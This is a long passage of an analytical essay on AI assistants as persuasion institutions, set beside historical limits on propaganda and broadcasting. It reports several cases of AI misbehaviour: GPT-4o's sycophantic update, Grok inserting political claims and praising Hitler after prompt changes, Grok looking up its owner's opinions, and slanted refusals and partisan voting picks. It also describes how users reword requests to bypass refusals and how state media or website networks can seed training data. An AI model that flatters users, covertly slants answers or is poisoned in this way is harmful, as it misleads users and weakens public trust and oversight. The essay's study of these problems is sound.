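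Linch, who writes for the research group Forethought, puts AI's overall persuasive ability between that of an ordinary person and an ordinary professional. That is lower than the experiments alone would suggest. Linch gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to have achieved in the world, though with moderate uncertainty.

### What the midterms can show

Tadepalli argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency has access to a superhuman persuader, its effects should be visible by now. By his account, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the midterms. Republicans did about 90% of that spending and lost badly. If AI messages had been changing minds, he would expect a late swing towards the party using them, which the polls would partly have missed. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

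The advertisements are poor evidence about chatbots. AI produced the pictures and words, but the viewer watched an ordinary advertisement and couldn't reply to it. We should expect such advertisements to have about as much effect as other campaign advertising, which is very little.

Polling errors have many causes. Supporters of one party may be less willing to answer surveys, and pollsters have to guess who will turn out. A four-point error in favour of Republicans could easily hide a one-point gain from AI. Any persuasion before the last polls would also be reflected in them already, so it wouldn't show up as a difference between the polls and the result.

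In any case, the expected effect is too small to detect by comparing election results with polls. Suppose one party's chatbots had held proper conversations with 1% of voters and converted 15% of them. The party's vote share would have risen by 0.15 percentage points. If the chatbots had converted only 1% of them, it would have risen by 0.01 points, and the comparison could not distinguish the two cases.

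Tadepalli also asks whether his readers have ever seen an AI account change someone's mind. He mentions that the Midas Project uncovered hundreds of fake accounts arguing for letting Nvidia sell chips to China. But people mostly notice the clumsy accounts. The AI accounts on ChangeMyView persuaded people who didn't know they were arguing with software.

The midterms are therefore much stronger evidence that AI has not visibly swung elections than that it persuades weakly once someone is listening. Tadepalli's own explanation is largely about whether people listen. He adds that participants in experiments probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly and treat the AI as a trusted source. He deliberately leaves out cases where an AI controls a platform. None of his evidence concerns a company promoting a view through an assistant that people already use, and only Kalla's trial comes close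 to testing that.

### A small effect on many people

An effect that is negligible for one person can still matter to an institution with enough reach. Suppose that an assistant has 100 million users in one country, and that its owner wants to change their view of a policy. The owner could slant the answers secretly, which in Kalla's trial moved opinion by one percentage point across all users. Or the owner could invite users to an openly persuasive conversation, which moved participants by 21 points. Suppose that 5% of users would sit through one. Then

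hidden persuasion: 100,000,000 × 0.01 = 1,000,000 people

open persuasion: 100,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.21 = 1,050,000 people

The two methods produce almost the same result, although the open conversation has 21 times the effect on each person it reaches. Open persuasion does better only if more than one user in 21, or about 4.8%, agrees to take part. Judging by the texting figures, this would be difficult. If between 1.7% and 10% of people reply, and a tenth to a fifth of those stay for a long conversation, between 0.2% and 2% of the people contacted have one. At those rates, open persuasion would change between about 36,000 and 420,000 minds. An invitation from an assistant that people use every day might get a better response than a text from a stranger, but nobody has measured that.

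This arithmetic assumes that the trial's effects would carry over to ordinary users of a commercial assistant, and that the small effect is real. The second assumption is less certain. If the true effect of hidden persuasion is zero, the first total is also zero. The effect could also be larger than one point. If 0.36 standard deviations correspond to 21 points, 0.034 should correspond to about two, which would double the first total.

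Both totals are probably too high for an owner who wants to push everyone in the same direction. Kalla's chatbot argued against whatever each participant already believed, but this owner could win over only the users who didn't already agree. If half of the assistant's users already agreed, the totals would fall to 500,000 and 525,000.

The effects may also last for different lengths of time. In the contest with the debaters, only about 15% of the AI's effect remained after ten months. If the effect of the open conversation faded at the same rate, about 155,000 of its 1.05 million converts would be left. The owner could invite people to another conversation, but fewer might accept. A hidden slant doesn't depend on people accepting an invitation, and it can continue for as long as nobody discovers it. It is unknown whether continuing it would increase the effect or only maintain it, and the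 one-point shift already includes whatever had built up over eight weeks.

A shift of one percentage point would not change the outcome of a vote on a policy that 60% of voters supported, but it could reverse a referendum that would otherwise have ended 50.5% to 49.5%. That would require the people who changed their minds to vote, and no rival assistant to be shifting its own users' views the other way.

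## Audits and incidents: who decides what assistants say

Kalla's chatbot argued covertly because a researcher had instructed it to, and the owner of a commercial assistant can also write its instructions. Several incidents since 2025 show that changes to these instructions reach users quickly and often have effects the company says it never intended.

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, that OpenAI released over Thursday and Friday, 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.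 ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The problem arose in post-training, when OpenAI scores a model's practice replies on qualities such as accuracy, safety and how much users like them, then trains the model to produce more replies like the high-scoring ones. This update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited flattery.

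OpenAI had some warning, because a few expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. But the model had done well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company didn't announce the update beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle.

The Catholic Church took decades to make its missionaries in China deliver a ruling from Rome. OpenAI took two days to change the manner of an assistant used by hundreds of millions of people, and about as long to change it back. OpenAI had not meant to make the assistant flatter users, so the episode is evidence that central control is fast, but not that it is precise.

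### Grok and South Africa

Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, also answers people publicly on his social network, X. On 14 May 2025 it began replying to unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, the claim that white farmers there are victims of an organised campaign of killing. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* cites a question about a baseball player's salary. The remarks stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted.

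xAI said in a statement, which IT-Online reproduced, that an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt had directed it "to provide a specific response on a political topic". Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that the change had bypassed the company's review process. Musk had promoted similar claims about South Africa, but there is no public evidence that he ordered the change.

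This is the closest known case to a propaganda ministry's daily instruction to editors. One edit put a political message into answers on every subject. People noticed it quickly because the instruction was clumsy.

Grok failed again in July, when it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) that an update on the night of 7 July had restored some old instructions for 16 hours. The company tested the lines one by one and blamed three: a description of Grok as unafraid to offend "people who are politically correct", an instruction to match the tone of the post it was answering, and an instruction to reply like a human. By this account, Grok copied extremist users because its instructions put being engaging ahead of its other values.

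Outsiders had suspected a different line. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the previous weekend, xAI had added an instruction to its published prompt that Grok should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". After the South African incident, the company had promised to publish Grok's prompts so that the public could review every change. Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda, wrote at the time that this might be "transparency theater". In July the programmer Simon Willison found that the line about political correctness in xAI's apology, which the company considered a cause of the incident, did not appear in the history of its published prompts.

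Musk was not satisfied with the repaired version of Grok either. Maginative (2025) quotes him complaining that he had spent several hours trying to fix its politics through the system prompt, but that "too much garbage" was coming from the underlying model. He found it surprisingly hard to get an assistant that was neither left-wing nor "MechaHitler". The effect of an instruction depends on the model, whose tendencies come from an enormous amount of other people's writing.

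In a third discovery that month, Willison noticed that Grok sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before answering a controversial question, according to Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025). He found no instruction to do this in the system prompt. He guessed that the model had information about who owned xAI and looked up the owner's opinion when asked for its own. Newspaper editors also learn to anticipate what a proprietor wants, and in both cases an outsider will not find an order.

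### Audits of political slant

An audit tests an assistant from outside by asking it the same questions many times and scoring the answers. In October 2026 Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 American midterm races, and instructed them to name one candidate and not to hedge. Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT chose the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). The two models named the same candidate in fewer than one race in ten.

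Local opinion made some difference, but Grok still chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts (65%). GPT still chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts (85%).

Much of Grok's preference seems to have come from what it looked up. Its searches turned up a Christian conservative voter guide for 39% of its answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, for 23%. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok declined to choose in 27 cases out of 30 when the researchers turned off web access. They also found that some Grok requests contained extra instructions that a user wouldn't see. An audit that looks at a model's opinions but not its search results could therefore miss much of its slant.

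OpenAI objected that the researchers had used the interface for software developers, while most people use ChatGPT, which it said is designed to be objective. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the ChatGPT and Grok apps did decline to answer the question. Parikh later used simple workarounds to get recommendations from the apps, and these largely matched the earlier results. He argues that the same leanings may affect less direct questions, such as which issues matter most in an election. This is plausible, and if true, it matters more than the forced choice, because few people order an assistant to pick their candidate. Only 8% of Americans say they use chatbots for election information, and most of those want to know where candidates stand.

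The percentages also measure how consistently a model favors one side, not how strongly. Someone who only slightly prefers one party will choose it every time if forced to pick. Neither result shows that anyone at either company intended the preference, since a model can acquire one from its training text, from the people who rate its replies, or from a search engine's ranking.

*Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* compared how favourably models from different regions rated political figures. It found that the divisions between regions largely followed those between languages. For example, a Russian model that supports only Russian and English is probably shaped much more by Russian text than Claude is. A company's home region also affects its choice of data and its moderation rules, and the comparison can't separate these influences.

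Refusals can be slanted too. In July 2026, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, published a test of chatbots. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude would write a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles III, but not one criticising Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid legal trouble for itself or its users, or the model may have learned the caution from its training text. In either case, the refusals protected leaders whose own governments punish criticism.

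### Rules that governments set

China has the most explicit political rules for assistants. Measures that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that would incite the overthrow of the socialist system or harm the nation's image. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before release. Companies registered 238 services in 2024. Officials also audit models by asking them politically sensitive questions. In a campaign from April to July 2025, they had several companies tighten their filters.

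*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) tested nine models by asking each of them 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers and sometimes false ones. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

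The gap shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, so the Chinese models weren't simply worse or more cautious about everything. The gap between models was also much larger than the gap between Chinese and English versions of the same question, so differences in training text can't account for all of it. The version of ChatGLM tested, which refused least, was released before the rules took effect. That fits with the rules causing the refusals, but the model also had academic origins, and Pan and Xu don't claim to have shown cause and effect.

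*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the logic behind the refusals by giving ten models requests that differed only in where the activity took place. Chinese models refused much more often when the setting was China than a foreign or fictional country. These models also refused requests to mobilize people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the proposed gathering was peaceful and supported the government. Earlier research found the same priority in China's censorship of social media, which tolerated much criticism but removed posts that could bring crowds together.

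The models applied this priority crudely, refusing some harmless criticism as well, although tests showed that they could distinguish criticism from organising. Liu and colleagues suggest that blocking too much is the safer mistake for a company that officials can punish for blocking too little. China's government sets a general rule and leaves companies to work out what would offend it, whereas the German propaganda ministry issued daily instructions.

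Such refusals withhold information more than they persuade. They fit the definition of a mass persuasion institution only when the assistant also promotes the official view, as some Chinese models do. The refusals can also reach people outside China, because every copy of an open model includes any restriction that developers trained into its weights. Liu and colleagues found the extra caution about China even in open models.

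The United States has used its purchasing power instead. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order doesn't cover sales to other customers, and a company that ignores it can still operate but risks losing government contracts.

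Neutrality is hard to define without taking sides, though, and the order's main example of an ideology to keep out is diversity, equity and inclusion policies. A company could comply by writing a separate system prompt for government customers. It could also decide that maintaining two versions isn't worth the effort, and then a condition meant for federal agencies would affect the assistant all its customers use.

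### Governments that influence other people's models

A government can affect what an assistant says without having authority over the company that makes it. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced one way this happens, through training data. State media are usually free to read and widely copied, while many independent newspapers charge readers or block the software that collects text for AI companies.

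Waight and colleagues examined CulturaX, a large public collection of web text for training language models. About 3.1 million of its Chinese-language documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a company couldn't remove most of them by blocking those sites.

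The team then tested whether such text changes a model. They further trained Llama 2, an open model with little Chinese in its training data, on one of three sets of documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same subjects and dates, or ordinary Chinese web pages. All three made its answers in Chinese more favourable to China's government, but the scripted news had the strongest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the new version gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The original model described China as an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 articles it described China as a democracy.

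Commercial models showed the predicted pattern. When GPT-3.5 answered political questions about China in both Chinese and English, human judges found the Chinese answer more favourable 75.3% of the time. On other subjects, they were split evenly. Across 37 countries where most speakers of the country's main language live, models tended to answer more favourably about a government in its own language if its press was less free. Messing (2026), a co-author, repeated the tests on current models and found the same pattern, with a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers.

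The 75.3% figure is the share of comparisons in which one answer was more favourable. It doesn't measure by how much, so many of the differences could be slight. Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what text they used. People who live under a repressive government may also praise it without being told to, out of conviction or fear. Waight and colleagues accept that the results of each of their studies could be explained in other ways, but no other explanation fits all six as well. They also think the influence so far has been unintentional.

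A network of websites called Pravda republishes huge numbers of pro-Kremlin articles in dozens of languages but has very few human readers. Some researchers concluded that the articles were mainly meant to be collected by the software that gathers text for AI companies, and called the practice "LLM grooming". Whether Russia is doing this deliberately is disputed. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time.

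Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested this in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a paper presented on a conference panel (University of Passau, 2026). They found that only about 5% of answers repeated false claims and 8% cited the network's sites. They attribute the problem mostly to data voids, subjects so obscure that reliable sources haven't covered them, so a search engine can return little besides unreliable ones.

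The two results differ partly because the questions were different. NewsGuard tested claims the network was known to have spread, and some of its prompts asked the chatbot to write an article presenting the claim as true. Alyukov's figure is probably closer to what an ordinary user would see. But both explanations could be true, since anyone who wanted to seed chatbots would do best to write about subjects that nobody else covers. Neither test can establish what the network's owners intended.

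### Advertisers

Advertising gives companies a commercial reason to influence answers. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT with American adults on the free plan or the cheapest paid one. It promised that ads would not affect answers and would appear separately with a label, and that advertisers would not see conversations. It also said it would keep ads away from sensitive subjects, including health and politics. The following month Anthropic said that Claude would carry no ads, partly because they would give the company a reason to keep people talking longer than they needed.

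OpenAI has promised not to sell answers, but it still has the incentive that worries Anthropic. A company that earns money from advertisements gains when people enjoy their conversations and come back. The GPT-4o update shows that giving more weight to what users like during training can make a model sycophantic, even without an advertiser involved.

Outsiders could partly check the promise by asking the same questions on accounts with and without advertisements, as long as the accounts use the same model. Any difference in how often the answers recommended an advertiser's products would be suspicious. Still, an owner that sells space to rival advertisers isn't centrally directing the messages. It becomes a political persuader only if it chooses among them for reasons other than money.

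### Rivals and the limits of control

The best argument against treating assistants as a new kind of propaganda ministry is that there are several of them. People who dislike both ChatGPT and Gemini can try Claude, Grok or a Chinese model. Switching takes a few minutes, whereas a German who wanted another source of news in 1941 had to commit a crime by listening to foreign radio. A company known to slant its answers would also give its rivals an obvious selling point.

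The owners' leanings may also offset one another. In Convovo's audit, two of the best-known models gave opposite advice in more than 90% of races. If their users were otherwise similar and equally numerous, much of the effect on an election would cancel out. But people may choose an assistant that already agrees with them, as many do with newspapers, and each owner would then reinforce its own side, somewhat like a partisan press.

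Competition protects users only if they notice a slant in an assistant's answers and can switch to one that answers differently. Accumulated memory makes switching harder, because a new assistant lacks the history that made the old one useful. Rival brands may also share a model, so a user who switches could get much the same answers. According to *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk* (Constantin, 2026), Musk said in October 2026 that a product called Grok Bot would use Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

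Rulers who control the whole market have other difficulties. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Eddie Yang argues that repression deprives AI of the data it needs, because censorship systems learn from examples of dissent and people under a repressive government hide what they think. In an experiment with Chinese censorship data, Yang found that the AI became less accurate as repression increased, especially during political crises. Text from freer countries can make up some of the loss, but the Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that such text has limits too, and that users keep inventing puns and euphemisms to avoid detection.

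Yang's article is about finding forbidden speech. Persuasion may need less of this information, because an assistant can present the official case without knowing who doubts it. But the argument does apply when the assistant adapts its case to the user. A user who suspects that the government reads the conversation will conceal the doubts the assistant would need to answer, just as Germans guarded their remarks around informants.

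Users can also get around restrictions on what a model will say. Liu and colleagues found that the Chinese models that refused most often weren't the hardest to bypass by rewording a request. Rory Truex, a political scientist, relays the hope that assistants might weaken dictatorships for this reason. That depends on users knowing what to ask for, and someone who has never heard of Liu Xiaobo has no reason to doubt an assistant that says he was a Japanese scientist.

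### Slant in private conversations

When a radio station changes its political line, opponents can record the broadcast, quote it and reply. Zu points out that an assistant's political conversations mostly have an audience of one. Similarly, Liu and colleagues observe that researchers can find and count deleted social media posts, but only the person who made a request knows that a model refused it.

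The known incidents therefore probably overrepresent conspicuous cases. Grok's remarks on South Africa appeared in public replies on X, often under posts about something else. GPT-4o's flattery was so heavy that people shared examples for amusement. But an instruction to mention the benefits of a tax proposal before its costs would produce accurate, relevant answers that few users would think to share.

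Comparing answers wouldn't help users much. Assistants word their replies differently even when two people ask the same question, and personalization adds further differences. If an owner raised the share of answers that favour one side from 50% to 55%, a user who asks 50 political questions a year would receive 27 or 28 favourable answers instead of 25. Chance commonly moves that number by three or four in either direction, so even someone who kept a careful record couldn't detect the change.

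An auditor can ask many more questions. The usual rule for comparing two percentages gives the number of answers needed from each version of the assistant:

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p)/d² = 16 × 0.25/0.05² = 1,600

Here p is the share of favourable answers, about a half, and d is the difference to detect. Collecting 1,600 answers is easy, but it is harder to find a version of the assistant without the slant for comparison, because the company may never have released one and rival models have slants of their own. An auditor who tested the assistant regularly could at least notice a sudden change, though an ordinary update can cause one too.

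Auditors also tend to use new accounts or the developers' interface, so the answers they get may differ from those given to people with a year of stored conversations. An assistant's owner could limit a slant to users in one region, or to those whose stored conversations suggest they are undecided, and an audit with blank accounts would miss it. No such case is known, but the usual audits wouldn't have found one.

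Leaks exposed some older propaganda. The German propaganda ministry had to send its instructions to editors all over the country, and some editors kept copies. But only a few employees need to see a change to an assistant's system prompt. Users can sometimes get a model to output its prompt, but a slant introduced in post-training leaves no written instruction for them to find.

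## Legal and institutional history: what limited earlier persuaders

Leaks depend on luck, but many older persuaders also worked under standing limits. Some gave people someone else to listen to or a way to leave. Others restricted what a government could spend, who could own a station or what a speaker could hide. Historians can often show that these limits changed what institutions did, but they have much less evidence that the limits changed what anyone believed.

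### Rival churches and the right to leave

In 1791 the First Amendment barred Congress from establishing a national religion, but several American states kept taxing residents to support Protestant ministers. Connecticut stopped in 1818, and Massachusetts was the last to stop, in 1833. The minister Lyman Beecher had fought the change in Connecticut but later called it "the best thing that ever happened to the State of Connecticut", because churches without tax money had to win people over themselves.

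The sociologists Roger Finke and Rodney Stark estimated that the share of Americans who belonged to a church doubled, from about 17% in 1776 to 34% in 1850. If competition caused the rise, ending state churches weakened central control over religious persuasion but exposed people to more of it. Whether competition was the cause is uncertain, because the early figures are rough and revivals, immigration and the settling of the frontier changed American religion in the same decades.

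A right to withdraw lets people avoid a message without leaving the institution. England's Elementary Education Act of 1870 let parents take a child out of religious lessons at any publicly funded elementary school. Schools had to hold these lessons at the beginning or end of a session, so that a withdrawn child missed no other lessons. Few parents used the right. Many villages had only an Anglican school, and Protestants from other churches complained that families were afraid to offend the parson or the landowner.

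Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, makes religion a regular subject in most state schools but lets parents decide whether their child attends and lets teachers refuse to teach it. Schools still expected every pupil to attend unless someone objected, until reforms made ethics an ordinary alternative. Arold, Woessmann and Zierow found that these reforms left people less religious as adults. This is the best evidence that letting people opt out can reduce an institution's influence. It also suggests that a right to opt out has more effect when people have an alternative.

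### Catholic priests and the Nazi vote

A rival institution can also weaken a political campaign. After the Nazi Party's success in the September 1930 election, Germany's Catholic bishops forbade believers to join it or vote for it, and threatened those who disobeyed with excommunication. Spenkuch and Tillmann (2014) estimate in *Elite Influence?* that Catholics were about 28 percentage points less likely than Protestants to vote for the party in November 1932, when it won 33.1% of the vote.

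Catholics and Protestants differed in other ways, including how many of them farmed. To isolate the effect of religion, Spenkuch and Tillmann used the Peace of Augsburg of 1555, which let each German prince choose his subjects' faith. Those choices still shaped the religious map in 1932. If they affected the Nazi vote only through religion, comparing places whose princes chose differently shows religion's effect. Nobody can prove that assumption, but the conclusion holds unless the princes' choices shifted the vote by more than about 12.5 points in some other way.

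The political views of local priests provide evidence that the clergy were responsible. The historian Kevin Spicer identified 138 Catholic priests who openly supported the Nazis. In the 2014 version of the study, the gap between Catholics and Protestants was at least 10 points smaller in places near one of these priests. In the version published in 2018, it was 32% to 41% smaller, according to Spencer (2020), in *Article Note*. The same places had shown no such difference in 1924. However, some priests may have spoken up because their parishioners had begun to favour the party after 1924.

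The bishops' influence relied on social pressure as well as persuasion. The religious gap in Nazi voting was 10 to 14 points smaller in cities than in the countryside, where a priest knew his parishioners and could watch what they did. Some Catholics may have privately agreed with the Nazis but voted against them to avoid trouble.

The Church warned just as persistently against the Communists, but Catholics were as likely as Protestants to vote for them. Spenkuch and Tillmann explain this with a simple model, in which voters dislike parties far from their own position and Catholics also pay a penalty for voting for anyone but the Catholic Centre Party:

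cost of a vote = (party's position − voter's position)² + penalty

Suppose that the Communists stand at 0 on a left-right scale, the Centre Party at 0.6 and the Nazis at 1. Suppose also that each Catholic votes for the party with the lowest score, which is the squared distance between voter and party, plus a penalty of 0.09 if the party is the Nazis or the Communists. For a Catholic at 0.85, the Nazis score 0.0225 + 0.09 = 0.1125 and the Centre Party 0.0625, so the penalty moves the vote from the Nazis to the Centre Party. For a Catholic at 0.10, the Communists score 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 and the Centre Party 0.25, so this voter still chooses the Communists. On this account, the warning worked where people had an acceptable alternative.

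The protection ended in March 1933, when Hitler was in power and the bishops withdrew their opposition and took a favourable position. Spenkuch and Tillmann report in their summary *Who voted (and didn’t) for Hitler, and why?* (2017) that parishioners' resistance then broke down too. The regime was also jailing opponents by then, so the bishops' decision can't be the only reason. Still, a centrally directed rival can stop opposing a persuader very quickly if its leaders change position.

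*From the Death of God to the Rise of Hitler* (Becker and Voth, 2023) similarly found that the Nazis won more votes and members where Christianity had only shallow roots, which it traced partly to the strength of old pagan practices. This suggests that attachment to another belief system matters, in addition to warnings from its leaders.

### Limits on what a government may say

The Committee on Public Information, which had organised the Four Minute Men, did not last long after the war that justified it. It ended its domestic work after the armistice of November 1918 and its foreign work the following June, according to the National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records*. President Wilson abolished it in August 1919, which stopped the committee completely, but only after it had delivered its message.

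Congress has also tried to control government persuasion through spending. A 1913 law bars agencies from hiring "publicity experts" without specific permission, and a 1919 law bars them from spending money to get the public to pressure Congress. Since 1951, spending laws have usually banned "publicity or propaganda" within the United States that Congress hasn't authorised. Protect Democracy's *There Are No Federal Funds for Propaganda* (2026) lists the three kinds of material that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, treats as illegal: purely partisan messages, messages that glorify an agency or official, and covert messages that seem to come from someone independent. Officials who knowingly spend money Congress hasn't given them can in principle face up to two years in prison.

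Enforcement is weak. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Agency Public Communications* (2012) explains that no single agency checks messages before they go out, so the authorities usually learn of a problem from a journalist or whistleblower. The laws don't define "propaganda", and the Justice Department has told agencies to ignore some of the GAO's conclusions. As of 2012, nobody had been prosecuted under the 1919 law. Agencies spent more than $900 million on advertising contracts in the 2010 financial year, much of it on military recruitment.

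The vague wording gives officials wide discretion. During the government shutdown of October 2025, the housing department's website blamed the "radical left". The housing secretary replied that this was "not about propaganda" but about telling Americans what was going on, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump officials face complaint over website banners blaming shutdown on Democrats*.

A case before the 2026 midterm elections shows how slowly the ban can work. On 23 September, television stations began showing government advertisements that promoted President Trump's agenda. One showed images of him while a choir sang "love me". The advertisements ended with the words "paid for by the U.S. government", and the border agency funded them. By 30 September they had aired more than 2,000 times, according to a complaint by the watchdog group CREW, *Trump’s taxpayer-funded propaganda ads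 violate multiple federal laws* (2026).

*When will taxpayer-funded pro-Trump ads end?* (The News International, 2026) reported that the government told a court it meant to stop the advertisements on 11 October, but avoided the question of whether they were legal. The next day, with only hours left in the campaign, a federal judge ordered the government to cancel any further showings (Klein and Stelter, 2026, *Judge orders Trump to halt taxpayer-funded ads with hours left*). Anyone with a television could see the advertisements and complain, yet the order came 19 days after they began.

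The Smith-Mundt Act of 1948 instead relied on national borders to limit persuasion. Its main purpose was to authorise broadcasting and other information work abroad, though people often describe it as a ban on domestic propaganda. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Public Diplomacy*, Congress added an explicit ban on distributing material from these programs at home only in 1972. In 1985 it also barred the use of the programs' money to influence American public opinion.

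The internet made the ban on distribution impractical, since a web page written for readers in Cairo can also be read in Chicago. Supporters of lifting the ban argued that Americans should be able to see what their government was telling foreigners, while critics feared that the government would start trying to persuade Americans. At the end of 2012, Congress passed a law lifting the ban. Since July 2013, American media have been able to request programmes from broadcasters such as Voice of America, according to *Facts About Smith-Mundt Modernization*, a page by USAGM, the agency that oversees these broadcasters.

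The 2012 change was narrower than its critics sometimes suggest. Under USAGM guidelines (2019), the agency still may not use its money to influence American opinion or try to build an audience in the United States. Some members of Congress want to restore the old ban, and *H.R. 5704* (2025), a House bill, would repeal the 2012 change. I know of no measurement of whether the old ban or the 2012 change affected what Americans believed.

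### Who controls the stations

West Germany tried to prevent another government takeover of broadcasting like Hitler's in 1933. After the war, the Allied occupiers set up regional public broadcasters under councils with members from churches, trade unions, employers, political parties and other groups, so that no single group could control the message.

Chancellor Konrad Adenauer tested this arrangement in 1960 by founding a television company that the federal government controlled. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled against him in February 1961. It held that broadcasting was mainly a matter for the states, and that the constitution's guarantee of free broadcasting barred the government or any one social group from dominating it. The states then created a second public channel, ZDF, with its own council.

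The court stopped the government from running a channel, but politicians kept some influence through the councils. In 2009 conservative politicians on ZDF's administrative council blocked a new contract for its editor-in-chief, Nikolaus Brender. In 2014 the court ruled that politicians and others close to the state could hold no more than a third of the seats on ZDF's supervisory bodies. Nobody has shown how much the councils changed viewers' opinions, because West Germany had no comparable region without them.

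The economists Ruben Durante and Brian Knight found that the main news programme on Italian public television moved to the right after Silvio Berlusconi's coalition won the 2001 election. Some left-leaning viewers switched to another public channel that leaned left. This is some evidence that public television can follow the government when it lacks independent supervision, and that having another channel to switch to reduces the damage.

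Ownership limits apply a similar idea to private companies. From 1975, an American rule generally stopped a company from buying both a daily newspaper and a television station in the same city. The Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters, dropped the rule in 2017, and the Supreme Court let the repeal stand in 2021. German law presumes that a television group has too much power over public opinion if its channels reach an average audience share of 30%.

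An owner can change what stations broadcast. Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain compared local stations that Sinclair Broadcast Group bought in 2017 with others in the same cities. After the purchase, Sinclair's stations covered more national politics, and their coverage moved to the right. In 2018 Sinclair also had presenters at dozens of stations read the same script about the dangers of false news, and a website edited the clips together to show them speaking in unison. This evidence does not show that any particular limit protected viewers from being persuaded.

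### The Fairness Doctrine

The American Fairness Doctrine regulated what broadcasters said rather than who owned them. From 1949 the FCC required stations to cover controversial public issues and to give opposing views a reasonable opportunity to be heard. It didn't require equal time, and a station could usually choose who presented the opposing view. In 1969 the Supreme Court upheld the doctrine, largely because there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted one.

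Critics argued that the doctrine discouraged speech. A station that broadcast a strong opinion might have to give away airtime or pay lawyers to answer a complaint, and it could avoid both by broadcasting something bland. The FCC was supposed to punish stations that ignored controversy, but rarely did. Officials could also use the doctrine against their opponents. The journalist Fred Friendly reported that people working for the Kennedy and Johnson administrations had organised complaints against conservative radio stations to make their broadcasts more expensive.

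The FCC accepted the argument that the fairness doctrine discouraged speech and stopped enforcing it in 1987. Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa later found that the share of AM radio stations with news or talk formats rose from about 7% that year to about 28% in 1995. The end of enforcement probably helped, but music was also moving to FM, and satellites had made it cheaper to distribute a national talk show. Much of the new talk was one-sided. The doctrine may therefore have reduced the amount of political speech while making it more balanced.

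Cigarette advertising provides the best evidence that compulsory replies can change behaviour. In 1967 the FCC decided that the fairness doctrine covered cigarette advertisements, so stations that carried them also had to broadcast warnings about smoking. Stations broadcast roughly one anti-smoking message for every three cigarette advertisements. Cigarette consumption per adult fell by about 7% between 1967 and 1970. In 1971 a new law banned broadcast cigarette advertisements, which also ended the stations' duty to carry the replies. Consumption then rose slightly for a few years.

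Taxes and news about health changed in the same period, so we can't credit the replies alone. But the rise after the ban is hard to explain if the advertisements were more powerful than the warnings. A smoker who watched television in 1969 heard both sides, whereas almost everyone in the AI persuasion experiments heard only one.

### Disclosing the source

Disclosure rules reveal who is behind a message without restricting its content. Since 1927, American broadcasters have had to announce who paid for sponsored programmes. The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938, which followed a congressional inquiry into Nazi propaganda, made people who did political work for foreign interests register with the government. Congress later required them to label their material too.

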